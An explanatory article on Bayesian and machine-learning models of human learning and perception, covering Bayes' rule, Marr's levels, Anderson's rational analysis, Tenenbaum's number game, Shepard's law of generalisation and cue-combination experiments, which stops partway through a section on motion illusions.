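# Bayesian and machine-learning models of human learning and decision-making

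## What it means to model a mind as a statistical learner

Bayesian and machine-learning models of cognition are mathematical accounts of how people perceive, learn, judge and choose. Cognitive scientists build them from probability theory, theories of learning from reward, and artificial neural networks. Researchers give a model roughly the information a person had, and the model predicts what the person will conclude or do. They can then run an experiment to measure how accurate the prediction is.

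Most of these models deal with induction, the step from limited evidence to a conclusion that goes beyond it. The evidence nearly always fits many explanations, and the learner has to settle on one. A child who hears the word "dog" while looking at a Labrador could take it to mean dogs, Labradors, mammals or pets. Perfors, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2011) list further candidates in *A tutorial introduction to Bayesian models of cognitive development*, including all running things and all dogs except Chihuahuas. Seeing more dogs will never rule out "mammal", and adults do not systematically point out what is not a dog. Young children learn the word anyway, often from a few examples.

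Adults also draw conclusions from very little evidence. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a learner who hears that the string "1, 2 → 3" is valid and has to guess another valid string. One learner might guess "3, 4 → 5", continuing along the number line, while another might guess "3, 4 → 3", assuming that valid strings share characters with the example. Both guesses fit the evidence, so the difference between them must come from the learners. Inductive bias is anything other than the data that makes a learner favour one hypothesis over another. It may be knowledge from earlier experience, a preference for simple explanations, or an inborn limit on what the learner can consider. Inductive bias is much of what makes the models interesting, because the conclusions people draw from little evidence give clues to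 their biases.

### Bayes' rule

Probability theory supplies a rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. It starts from a hypothesis space, *H*, the set of explanations that the learner can consider. Each hypothesis *h* has a prior, P(*h*), which is how probable the learner holds it to be before seeing the data. It also has a likelihood, P(*d* | *h*), which is how probable the data *d* would be if *h* were true. From these the rule gives the posterior, P(*h* | *d*), the probability of the hypothesis once the learner has taken the data into account:

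P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) ÷ (the sum of P(*d* | *h′*) × P(*h′*) over every hypothesis *h′* in *H*)

The posterior probability of a hypothesis is its prior plausibility multiplied by how well it predicts what happened, divided by the sum of the same products for all the hypotheses so that the posteriors add up to one. Because the two factors are multiplied, a hypothesis that is very weak on one must be very strong on the other to end up probable. Because the total is fixed, any belief that one hypothesis gains must come from its rivals. No data can increase belief in an explanation outside the hypothesis space.

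Suppose there are two bags of poker chips. In bag A 70% of the chips are red, in bag B 30% are, and the rest are blue. Someone picks a bag by tossing a coin, draws a chip, puts it back and draws again. Both chips are red. The probability of two reds is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if the bag is A and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if it is B. The coin toss made the priors equal, so they cancel, and the odds are 49 to 9 in favour of A. The posterior probability of A is therefore 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%.

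Now suppose the person drew the bag from a storeroom where nine bags in ten are of type B. The products become 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.049 for A and 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 for B, and the posterior for A falls to about 38%. B is now the better guess, even though the chips are the same. A third red chip would raise the posterior for A to about 59%, making A the better guess again.

The likelihoods in this example depend on an assumption about how the chips were chosen. If someone had looked into the bag and deliberately picked two red chips, their color would carry no information about which bag it was. Perfors and colleagues give the example of coughing. If 80% of the people on a bus are coughing, a new virus may be spreading, but the same share in a doctor's waiting room is little evidence of one, because people go there when they are sick. A generative model describes how the world produces observable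 events, including their hidden causes, and inference works backwards from the events to those causes. In the chip example, the choice of bag is hidden and the random draws are visible. In a model of social judgement, the hidden cause might be another person's goal, and the visible events that person's movements.

Nobody disputes Bayes' theorem, which follows directly from the definition of conditional probability, but people do dispute whether probabilities should represent degrees of belief and whether a rational agent must replace the prior with the posterior when evidence arrives. *Bayesianism* (Rescorla, 2024) reports the classic defence that an agent who breaks these rules can be led to accept, as fair, a series of bets that loses money in every possible outcome. Some philosophers doubt that exposure to a sure loss is always a sign of irrationality. The answer matters less to a psychologist,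 because how well the rule describes people is a separate question from whether it is the definitive standard of rationality.

### Statistics about people and statistics in people

Scientists in many fields use Bayes' rule to analyse data without committing to any view of the mind. Kruschke (2011), in *Bayesian models of mind, psychometric models, and data analytic models*, distinguishes uses of Bayes' rule by what the numbers in the model refer to. A researcher might fit a downward-sloping line to records of ice cream sales and sleeve lengths at different times of year. The slope describes a trend in the records and need not correspond to anything in the processes that produced them. A researcher might also use one person's ratings of how similar various items are to estimate a kind of map of how that person arranges the items mentally. The numbers in this second model describe a mind, but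 the researcher is still the one doing the inference.

A Bayesian model of mind treats the person as carrying out Bayesian inference. Kruschke's example is the perception of curved surfaces. The data are the light falling on the retina, the hypotheses are combinations of shape and lighting direction, and the prior strongly favours light from above, as from the sun and sky. The posterior then favours shapes that make sense under overhead light, unless there is strong contrary evidence. These priors are in the observer's head, so an experimenter cannot observe them directly and needs further assumptions to measure them.

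Whether researchers should analyze data with Bayesian methods and whether the mind works in a Bayesian way are separate questions. Kruschke recommends Bayesian data analysis but says he is agnostic about Bayesian models of mind. A laboratory could use Bayesian statistics to show that its volunteers do not reason in a Bayesian way.

### Marr's levels

The claim that people's inferences resemble Bayesian ones is ambiguous, since it could be about the results or about the mental steps. Researchers usually separate these two meanings using a framework from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. Marr (1982) illustrated it with a supermarket cash register, which adds prices rather than multiplying them because addition meets the requirements for a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into two piles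 and paid for separately, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together, these requirements define addition. An account of what problem a system solves and what the right solution is belongs to the computational level.

A computational-level account leaves open how the machine adds. The machine might hold the numbers in decimal or binary form, and might work from the right-hand column and carry. The algorithmic level describes the steps and representations a system uses to solve its problem. The implementation level, below that, describes the physical system that carries out those steps. A child with a pencil and a machine full of transistors may follow the same procedure. Marr warned scientists against neglecting the computational level, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone.

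Most Bayesian models of cognition address Marr's computational level. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, quote Chater, Tenenbaum and Yuille as saying that "there is no commitment concerning how the cognitive system actually attempts to solve" the problem. They also note that Marr sought the function that the visual system really computes, if in idealised form, whereas the Bayesian modeller characterises the function that the mind *should* compute and assumes that the actual mind comes near it. This leaves more room for a misfit between model and behaviour, and makes it harder to say when a misfit refutes the model.

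The chips example shows why giving the same answers as Bayes' rule is weak evidence that a person follows its steps. With these two bags and equal priors, the odds for A are 7/3 raised to the power of the number of red chips minus the number of blue ones, so two extra reds give odds of 49 to 9. Someone who kept count of how many more reds than blues had been drawn, and had learned how much confidence each count deserves, would agree with Bayes' rule exactly without ever multiplying a prior by a likelihood. Griffiths and colleagues warn more generally that behaviour consistent with Bayesian inference tempts people to assume that the mind uses something like Bayes' rule, when quite different mechanisms could approximate the same answers.

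Peebles and Cooper (2015), in *Thirty years after Marr's Vision*, criticize Bayesian work for concentrating on the computational level and playing down the algorithmic level below it, much as reductionist neuroscience plays it down from below. Bayesian modellers have tried to address this with theories of approximation. One proposal is that the mind approximates a probability distribution by sampling, which means drawing a limited number of examples from it. For instance, a person might imagine a few ways the afternoon could go and plan for those. According to resource-rational theories, people make the best use of limited time, memory and computation, even where the result falls short of the ideal answer.

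### Learning from reward and learning in networks

Other models start from a learning procedure, such as reinforcement learning, in which the learner uses reward to learn which actions to take. The learner tries an action, registers how well it turned out, and becomes more or less inclined to repeat it. In the simplest forms of reinforcement learning, the learner needs no hypothesis about why an action leads to reward.

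A neural network is a system of simple connected units. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, weighted by the strength of each connection, and its activity depends on the sum. Training adjusts the connection strengths until the network produces suitable outputs for given inputs. A network with enough connections can fit many patterns, including accidental ones, so researchers test it on held-out data, which was not used in training.

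A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, usually with further training to follow instructions or reason. These models routinely learn from trillions of words and word fragments, whereas Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates of 10 million to 100 million words for a human learner. They attribute the gap to inductive bias, meaning that people favour the right sort of hypothesis sooner and so need fewer words to find it.

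Training can also change a network's biases. In meta-learning, researchers train a network on many small tasks so that it learns a new one quickly. Suppose each task shows a few pictures, some belonging to a category and some not, and shape always determines which pictures belong. After enough of these tasks, the network will use shape to classify unfamiliar categories too, whereas it would use colour if colour had determined membership. In-context learning means learning a task from examples in the input, without changing the network's connection strengths. For example, a language model given three words paired with their opposites can then supply the opposite of a fourth.

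Opinion on how these networks relate to Bayesian models has changed. In *Probabilistic models of cognition*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2010) contrasted the Bayesian approach with connectionism, which uses neural networks as models of the mind. Connectionists started with a mechanism and observed what behaviour emerged from it, while Bayesian modellers started with the function and asked about mechanism later. Griffiths and colleagues treated children's fast generalisation as evidence against the networks of the day, whose biases were too weak. By 2025 Griffiths, with other co-authors, was arguing that networks offer an increasingly complete account at the algorithmic level, in large part because of meta-learning. The two kinds of model can therefore describe the same learner, with the Bayesian model specifying the problem and its ideal solution and the network providing a way to approximate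 that solution.

### How the approach developed

The mathematics goes back to Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace in the eighteenth century. In the 1950s and 1960s, Ward Edwards and other psychologists brought statistical decision theory into the laboratory and compared how people revised their beliefs with what Bayes' rule prescribes. According to the entry on Bayesian models of cognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people moved in the right direction but were "conservative", changing their minds less than the evidence warranted. In the example of the two red chips, a conservative reasoner would go up from 50% but stop short of 84%. In the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's demonstrations of systematic error in probability judgement persuaded many theorists that the rule was a standard to aim for but a poor description of how people reason.

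Interest in Bayesian models returned with the work of Roger Shepard and John Anderson. Instead of studying explicit probability judgements, Shepard (1987) used Bayes' rule to derive how any intelligent creature ought to generalise from one object to another. Anderson (1990) broadened this approach into rational analysis, which explains behaviour by deriving the best solution to the problem the mind faces, and applied it to memory, categories, causes and problem solving. Rescorla adds that the older findings no longer seemed fatal because a person may violate Bayes' rule in deliberate judgement while their visual system conforms to it.

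After 2000 researchers built far more ambitious models, largely because statistics and machine learning had produced methods for computing them. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that approximate a posterior with long runs of random draws, made it practical to work with hypothesis spaces too large for exact calculation. Hypotheses could now be causal diagrams, grammars or small computer programs. Hierarchical Bayesian models, which learn both the particular case and their own priors from experience, gave an account of how a learner comes to need less data over time. The textbook *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, edited by Griffiths, Chater and Tenenbaum (2024), gathers this work into 22 chapters, including one on neural networks and another on resource-rational analysis.

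Machine learning has also drawn on the study of the mind. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt published the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, in *Psychological Review*. The psychologist David Rumelhart was first author of the 1986 *Nature* paper on backpropagation, still the main method for adjusting connection strengths. More recently, linguists and cognitive scientists led early efforts to find out what language models represent internally, and computer scientists have applied Marr's levels to their own systems. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on levels of analysis applies them to an artificial agent that learns from reward. Maximising total reward is the computational level, the network and its learning procedure are the algorithmic level, and the graphics chips are the implementation level.

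## How a model is derived from the problem a learner faces

Before testing anyone, a modeller can work out what a good learner should conclude from some evidence. This derivation shows whether a task that people seem to manage is possible, and under what assumptions.

### Rational analysis

Anderson, in *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis*, sets out the procedure in six steps:

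1. State precisely what the cognitive system is trying to achieve.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which the system is adapted.
3. Assume as little as possible about the limits on computation.
4. Derive the behaviour that would best achieve the goal.
5. Compare that behaviour with experimental results.
6. If the predictions are off, revise the assumptions and repeat.

The procedure assumes that the mind makes the best use of the information it has. Anderson treats this assumption as a hypothesis and judges it by the predictions it leads to. He does not base it on evolution, which often fails to optimise.

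Anderson's main example is memory. A library's search system cannot identify with certainty the book a reader wants, so the best it can do is rank the books by how likely each is to be the right one. Anderson argues that people face the same problem when they search their memories, where the goal is to find what is needed without wasting effort on the rest. The best policy is to go through memories from the most to the least likely to be needed, and to stop when the expected loss from missing the next one falls below the expected loss from retrieving it for nothing. If missing a needed memory is 99 times as bad as retrieving a useless one, the search should stop at memories with less than a 1% chance of being needed.

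To describe the environment, Anderson borrowed a model of library loans in which some books are more popular than others, popularity fades with time, and loans occur at random. The model gives the probability that someone will need an item now, given how often people have used it and how long it has been in the collection. If people retrieve a memory faster when they are more likely to need it, the model predicts two familiar findings. Practice speeds up recall by large steps at first and then by ever smaller ones, and unused memories fade along roughly the curve that experimenters observe. The weak point is step two, the description of the environment, because it relies on library records instead of records of people's daily lives. Anderson admits that it is nearly impossible to follow people around and record when they need each fact.

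The same analysis covers the fan effect. The more facts people have learned about a lawyer, the longer they take to recognise any one of them, such as "The lawyer is in the park". Anderson's earlier theory attributed this to a fixed amount of mental activation spreading along more paths. According to the rational analysis, someone who knows *n* facts about the lawyer should give each a probability of about 1/*n* of being the one needed. The number of facts and the probability of needing each one usually change together, so Anderson ran an experiment that separated them by testing some facts more often than others. He found that recognition time depended on the probability rather than the number of facts. The mind might still keep track of that probability through spreading activation.

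### The number game

A number-guessing game illustrates every part of a Bayesian derivation. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum asked eight people to imagine a computer program that accepts only some of the numbers up to 100. They saw one or four accepted numbers, supposedly picked at random, and rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 other numbers.

Tenenbaum's model had 5,083 hypotheses, each a set of numbers that the program might accept. Some were mathematical, such as the even numbers, the squares or the multiples of ten, and the rest were runs of consecutive numbers, such as 16 to 23. The model split half of the prior probability equally among the mathematical sets and gave the other half to the runs, with more for those of medium length than for very short or very long ones.

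The likelihood follows from assuming that the examples are picked at random. If a set *h* contains |*h*| numbers, each has a probability of 1/|*h*| of being picked, so the probability of *n* examples is (1/|*h*|)*ⁿ* if they all belong to the set and zero otherwise. Among sets that contain all the examples, smaller ones therefore have a higher likelihood, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle.

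The range contains six powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and fifty even numbers. With equal priors, "powers of two" is favored over "even numbers" by 50 to 6, or about 8 to 1, after the single example 16. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratio is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. A program that picked even numbers at random would produce four powers of two only about once in 4,800 attempts.

To predict whether the program accepts a further number, the learner adds up the posteriors of all the sets that contain it. The sums are easy to follow with just four hypotheses and equal priors:

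| Hypothesis | Numbers in the set | Posterior after 16 | Posterior after 16, 8, 2, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two | 6 | 51% | 99.98% |
| Square numbers | 10 | 31% | 0 |
| Multiples of four | 25 | 12% | 0 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 6% | 0.02% |

After the learner has seen only 16, the number 32, which belongs to three of the four sets, has a 69% chance of being accepted, compared with 49% for 36 and 6% for 10. After all four examples, 32 is almost certain to be accepted, and 36 and 10 are almost ruled out. The same method produces graded guesses after one example and what looks like rule-following after four.

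People's ratings changed in the same way. After seeing 16 alone, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with 8 somewhat above 9 and 17 somewhat above 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every power of two close to 1 and nearly every other number close to 0. But after 16, 23, 19 and 20, ratings fell gradually with distance, dropping below one half about two or three places beyond the highest and lowest examples. The model also produces this gradual decline, because many overlapping ranges remain plausible and it averages over them. For example, the range from 16 to 23 contains eight numbers and the range from 15 to 24 contains ten, so the four examples favour the shorter range by only about 2.4 to 1.

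The size principle needs a sensible prior. Given the examples 2, 8, 16 and 64, it favours the set containing only those numbers over "powers of two" by about 5 to 1, yet nobody guesses that set. Tenenbaum's model excludes such sets from the hypothesis space because people would find them implausible, so much of the model's success depends on starting with the right hypotheses. Tenenbaum based them on an earlier analysis of people's similarity judgments for the digits 0 to 9, which found the same two kinds of set.

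The full model accounted for 91% of the variation in the ratings. A version without the size principle accounted for 74%, and one that always chose the smallest fitting set instead of averaging accounted for 47%. The sample was only eight people, and wider testing has found some wrong predictions. For example, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) report in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* that after 66 and 78 the model favours "multiples of six", which most people overlook or find less compelling.

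Like the inference from the poker chips, the size principle depends on the examples being picked at random. If the learner had proposed the number 16 and the program had accepted it, that answer would have been certain under every set containing 16, so the sizes of the sets would have made no difference. In *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) call the case for treating the principle as a law of generalisation "far from conclusive".

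### Shepard's law of generalisation

The right hypotheses also depend on the problem. Someone who knows that the program accepts 60 might think it more likely to accept 50 than 51, because 50 shares more mathematical properties with 60. A doctor who knows that 60 is a healthy level of some hormone should think 51 more likely to be healthy than 50, because healthy levels probably form an unbroken range and 51 is closer to 60. Roger Shepard's theory addresses problems like the doctor's. In *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, Shepard and Kannappan (1990) give its central assumption, which is that the learner takes the first item to lie in a "consequential" region whose location, size and shape are otherwise unknown.

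The derivation is simplest on a single scale. Let the region be a stretch of length *s* that contains the first item. If all such positions are equally likely, the chance that the region also contains a second item at distance *d* is 1 − *d*/*s*, or zero if *d* is greater than *s*. The learner does not know *s*, and so averages this chance over all possible lengths, weighting each by its probability. Short regions drop out of the average at small distances and only long ones are left at large distances, so the average falls steeply at first and then levels off. If the probability of length *s*, once the learner has seen the first item, is proportional to *s* × e^(−*s*/*σ*), where *σ* is the most probable length, the average works out as exactly

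*g*(*d*) = e^(−*d*/*σ*)

This is exponential decay, in which each equal increase in distance reduces the probability by the same proportion. If *σ* is 10, the second item has a 37% chance of sharing the property at distance 10 and a 14% chance at distance 20. Shepard found that many other assumptions about the size of the region give nearly the same curve.

Testing the law requires a measure of psychological distance. Shepard used multidimensional scaling, which turns people's similarity judgements, or how often they confuse items, into a map with similar items close together. The method assumes that similarity declines with distance but does not assume a particular shape for the decline, so the data could have shown a straight line. Shepard found roughly exponential curves for shapes, speech sounds, Morse code signals and colours, with the colour data coming from pigeons as well as people.

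The range of these results is one reason to consider the law universal. The other is that its derivation does not refer to brains or any particular species. Any creature that has to guess how far a consequence extends, and knows as little as Shepard's learner does, should generalise in this way. Shepard meant the law to hold for intelligent beings anywhere in the universe.

Most of the early evidence came from small sets of simple, artificial stimuli. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) used photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, 120 of each. Some participants rated how similar two pictures were. Others read that the animal in one picture had a made-up enzyme and rated how likely the animal in the other was to have it too. Across 605,019 judgements, the exponential curve's predictions correlated with the ratings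 at 0.96 on average, after a correction for noise. The result extends the law to much richer stimuli, but all the participants lived in the United States, which is a narrow base for calling it universal.

Other assumptions lead to the same curve, so a good fit to it is weaker support for Shepard's explanation. Sims, in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, derives the curve from efficient coding, which means making the best use of a limited capacity to process information. Frank (2018), in *The Price equation program*, argues that the details of both theories are unnecessary. Frank assumes that a reasonable perceptual scale has no privileged zero, so adding the same amount to every distance must leave the ratios between similarities unchanged. Only an exponential curve meets this requirement. Separating these explanations requires a case where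 they disagree. Shepard's theory also predicts that the curve should change shape as the learner finds more items with the consequence, to match where the consequence actually occurs, and testing this could help separate them.

### Learning the prior

Both derivations take the prior as given. A hierarchical Bayesian model learns its prior through an additional level of more general hypotheses about what to expect in cases of this kind.

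A learner is drawing from large bags of black and white marbles and considers two theories equally probable. One is that every bag holds a single colour, with black and white bags equally common. The other is that every bag holds an even mixture. The learner draws a black marble from one bag. The next marble from that bag is certain to be black under the first theory and has a 50% chance of being black under the second, so the overall probability of black is 75%.

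Another learner has already drawn two marbles from each of five bags, and every pair matched in colour. A pair is certain to match if each bag holds a single colour, and has a one-half probability of matching if the bags are mixed, so the five pairs favour the single-colour theory by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. When this learner draws a black marble from a sixth bag, the probability that the next one is black is about 98%. The first learner also saw one marble from the bag, but the second learner's prior, learned from the other five bags, makes that marble far more informative. Word learning may work the same way. A child who sees that balls share a shape, and that cups do too, can infer that objects with the same name usually have the same shape, and can then extend a new name to other objects of that shape after one example.

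In *How to Grow a Mind*, Tenenbaum, Kemp and colleagues (2011) call the speed of such learning "the blessing of abstraction". A learner can grasp the general pattern early because marbles from every bag give evidence about it, while only the marbles from one bag give direct evidence about that bag's contents. This matters for the dispute over innate knowledge, since strong expectations that appear early in life could have come from experience.

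### Graphs, grammars and programs

Bayes' rule requires only that a hypothesis assign probabilities to the possible data, so modellers can ask which form of knowledge best explains people's inferences. Griffiths and colleagues describe a task in which people learned that, for example, horses, cows and dolphins had some property, then judged whether all mammals had it. A model that arranged the animals on a branching tree predicted people's answers better than one that placed them on a flat map. When people instead judged whether an artefact found near Houston, Durham and Orlando would also be found near all major American cities, the map model predicted their answers better.

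Structure also makes learning feasible by reducing the number of possibilities. Ten objects can form 1,024 sets, but if concepts must correspond to branches of a tree that splits in two at each fork, only nine candidates remain. A graph with arrows from causes to effects is a natural way to represent causal knowledge. Tenenbaum and colleagues describe a medical example with six diseases and ten symptoms. These 16 conditions could form about 10⁴⁶ causal networks, but only about 10¹⁸ if the learner knows which conditions are diseases and that arrows run only from diseases to symptoms. Given the records of 80 patients, a model without this framework still inferred false links, while a hierarchical model learned the framework and identified the links almost perfectly.

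Grammars suit language because a few rules can generate an unlimited number of sentences. Children hear almost only correct sentences, so how they could learn which sentences are wrong has long been a puzzle, and some theorists took this as proof of strong innate knowledge. The size principle suggests an answer. A grammar that allows too much spreads its probability over many sentences that nobody says, so each sentence the child hears makes a stricter grammar more probable by comparison. Programs are more flexible than grammars. They can express rules such as "the largest blue object in the set" by combining simple operations, with a prior that favours short programs. But Tenenbaum and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" how to constrain learning effectively when hypotheses can be almost any program.

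### What a derivation can establish

A successful derivation proves that a good learner would behave in a certain way, given a particular goal, set of hypotheses and process that generates the data. If these assumptions are realistic, that is enough to refute a claim that the learning is impossible without something more. The derivation cannot show that people behave this way. A match with results that were already known is also weaker support for the model than it seems if, as critics complain, the modeller could choose the assumptions to fit.

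Like other accounts at Marr's computational level, a derivation does not specify the mechanism. Shepard and Kannappan implemented the theory of generalisation in a neural network. Tenenbaum suggested that the brain might handle the number game with separate circuits for similarity and for rules, each of which approximates the Bayesian answer well under different conditions. Cheng (2002), in *Generalization and Tinbergen's four whys*, relates Shepard's law to the four questions that the biologist Niko Tinbergen thought one should ask about any behaviour. The law explains what an animal gains by generalising as it does, but not how the behaviour evolved, how it develops in the individual or what mechanism produces it.

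## Experiments on perception and movement

In the number game, the modeller had to decide which hypotheses people consider and how probable they find each one. Experiments on perception leave the modeller less to decide. The main quantity in the model is a person's uncertainty about something like the height of a block, and an experimenter can measure it by having the person judge similar blocks many times and recording how much the judgements vary. The model then uses that measurement to predict what the same person will do in a new condition, with no free parameters (numbers the modeller can adjust after seeing the results).

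Experiments on perception and movement compare people with an ideal observer, a model that performs a task as well as possible given the same noisy information. The idea behind it goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, who argued in the nineteenth century that perception is an unconscious best guess about what is in the world.

### Combining sight and touch

Suppose a person looks at a block while holding it between finger and thumb. Sight gives one measurement of its height, *x*₁, and touch gives another, *x*₂. Each is the true height *h* plus a random error from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, with standard deviation *σ*₁ for sight and *σ*₂ for touch, and the two errors are independent. If all heights are equally probable beforehand, the best estimate is the height with the highest likelihood. The likelihood is proportional to

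e^(−(*x*₁ − *h*)²/2*σ*₁²) × e^(−(*x*₂ − *h*)²/2*σ*₂²)

and is highest where (*x*₁ − *h*)²/*σ*₁² + (*x*₂ − *h*)²/*σ*₂² is smallest. Setting the derivative of this sum to zero gives

*h* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *w*₁ = (1/*σ*₁²) ÷ (1/*σ*₁² + 1/*σ*₂²) and *w*₂ = 1 − *w*₁

The estimate is a weighted average, and each weight is proportional to 1 divided by the variance (the square of the standard deviation). Because the errors are independent, the variance of the estimate is *w*₁²*σ*₁² + *w*₂²*σ*₂², which simplifies to

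*σ*² = *σ*₁²*σ*₂² ÷ (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)

This is always smaller than either variance alone, so even a poor second cue helps if it gets the right weight.

For example, sight indicates 55 mm with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and touch indicates 60 mm with a standard deviation of 2 mm. The variances are 1 and 4, so sight gets a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 60 = 56 mm, with a variance of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.89 mm. A plain average would give 57.5 mm with a standard deviation of about 1.12 mm, which is less precise than sight alone.

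*Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) describes an experiment that Marc Ernst and Martin Banks published in 2002 as the classic test of this rule. Four volunteers judged which of two raised bars, presented one after the other, was taller. They saw the bars in three dimensions through special glasses and felt them through two devices that pushed back against the thumb and index finger. The bars were simulated, so a bar could look one height and feel another. Ernst and Banks could also make sight less reliable by scattering the dots that made up the picture.

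They began by testing each sense separately. The volunteers could tell bars apart fairly reliably by touch alone when the heights differed by about 8.5% of the 55 mm standard. By sight alone, they needed a difference of 4% with the clearest picture and 20% with the noisiest. These thresholds are proportional to the standard deviations in the formula, so they determine the weights: sight should get about 82% of the weight with the clearest picture and about 15% with the noisiest.

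The volunteers then saw and felt the bars at the same time. In each pair, one bar could look up to 6 mm taller or shorter than it felt, and the experimenters worked out which ordinary bar seemed equally tall. If a bar looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall, the rule predicts a match close to 57 mm with the clearest picture and 53 mm with the noisiest. As the picture got noisier, the volunteers' matches moved from the seen height towards the felt height much as predicted. Their judgements were also more precise with both senses than with either alone, by about the right amount. This part of the prediction is harder to test because the expected improvement is at most 29%, which occurs when the two senses are equally reliable. With the clearest picture, the predicted threshold is 3.6%, barely better than the 4% for sight alone.

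The noise in the picture changed at random from trial to trial and the volunteers got no feedback, so they must have adjusted the weights within the second that each bar was present. The result also explains why sight usually dominates touch in judgements of size. Sight is usually more precise, and when Ernst and Banks made it less precise, touch dominated. Ernst and Banks pointed out that the brain could produce the same weighting without calculating a variance, by multiplying the activity of two groups of neurons, one for each sense. This would work because activity spreads over more neurons when a signal is unclear.

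Optimal weighting has also predicted judgments based on cues from a single sense. In *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, Allen and Goldreich (2026) asked people to judge the size of a disk held edge-on between thumb and index finger. People had two cues, the distance between their fingers and the dent that the disk's curved edge made in the skin. Optimal weighting described their judgments better than a simple average or reliance on the better cue alone. It fits less well in some less natural tasks. In *Multisensory integration in virtual interactions with distant objects*, Kirsch and Kunde (2019) had people enclose objects on a screen with cursors that they moved by hand. Information from the body affected what people saw in the expected direction, but the size of the effect differed systematically from the optimal prediction.

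### Learning a prior for reaching

Ernst and Banks assumed a flat prior. In *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning*, Körding and Wolpert (2004) instead created a prior in the laboratory by controlling what people experienced. Ten people reached for a target 20 cm away without seeing their hand. A cursor represented the finger, but the computer hid it at the start and shifted it sideways by a different amount on each trial. The shifts averaged 1 cm to the right, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Halfway through the reach, the cursor flashed for a tenth of a second as a clear dot, a small cloud of dots or a large cloud, or did not appear at all. To hit the target, people had to estimate the shift and correct for it.

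When both distributions are Gaussian, a prior works like a second cue, and the best estimate is a weighted average of the shift a person sees and the average shift of 1 cm. The less reliable the flash, the more weight the prior should get. Körding and Wolpert inferred how uncertain people were about each kind of flash from their errors. With those values, the model gives these estimates for a flash that appears to show a shift of 2 cm:

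| Flash halfway | Inferred standard deviation | Best estimate of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Clear dot | 0.36 cm | 1.66 cm |
| Small cloud | 0.67 cm | 1.36 cm |
| Large cloud | 0.80 cm | 1.28 cm |
| None | no information | 1.00 cm |

After 1,000 practice trials, people pointed 0.97 cm to the left of the target when there was no flash, almost exactly cancelling the average shift. They relied more on the average shift as the flash became more blurred.

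The design ruled out two simpler strategies. People who trusted the flash completely would have been on target on average, however blurred it was. People who learned by trial and error how far to move for each position of the flash, without representing uncertainty, would have made the same corrections for the clouds as for the clear dot, because they saw where the cursor ended up only on trials with the clear dot. In a second experiment, six other people practised with shifts that clustered around two values 4 cm apart, and their corrections followed the curved pattern that a two-peaked prior predicts.

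Körding and Wolpert could not measure visual uncertainty separately, because even people new to the task have some unknown prior. They therefore described the match with the Bayesian model as qualitative. Their experiment is a weaker test than the one with the bars, in which separate measurements determined the weights in advance.

Duffy, Igan and colleagues (2021), in *On Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning*, reanalysed the data trial by trial and rejected the Bayesian interpretation. They pointed out that someone who repeats the last correction will also be right on average, without having learned the distribution. On trials without a flash, people's responses depended on the last shift they had seen. The analysis found no separate effect of the running average, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one. When the last visible shift was 1 cm larger, the finger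 moved only about 0.29 cm further, so most of the correction did not depend on that trial. These results fit a learner who tracks the average while giving extra weight to recent experience.

Duffy and colleagues also concluded that people were less sensitive to the clear dot than to the clouds. In their main analysis, each centimetre of sideways displacement in the flash went with 0.32 cm of displacement in the final cursor position for the clear dot, and with 0.44 cm and 0.48 cm for the clouds. These figures are hard to accept as evidence against the original claim, because a lower figure can mean more use of the flash. Someone who used the flash perfectly would bring the cursor to the target wherever the flash had appeared, making the figure zero. However, Duffy and colleagues report the same conclusion with other measures.

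### A prior for slow movement

Some priors may come from a lifetime of visual experience and could explain certain illusions. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, studied a narrow, slanted rhombus that moves horizontally across a screen. People see it move horizontally when it contrasts strongly with the background, but diagonally when the contrast is low. A fatter rhombus appears to move horizontally at both contrasts.

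The illusion arises because local information about motion is ambiguous. An observer watching a long straight edge through a small window can see only the part of its movement at right angles to the edge, because sliding along the edge changes nothing in view. Each edge is therefore consistent with many combinations of speed and direction. Earlier theories combined information from the edges by fixed rules, such as finding the single motion consistent with every edge or averaging the motions at right angles to them. The first rule fits what people see at high contrast, while the second fits what they see when the rhombus is narrow and low in contrast, so theorists had to switch rules depending on the image.

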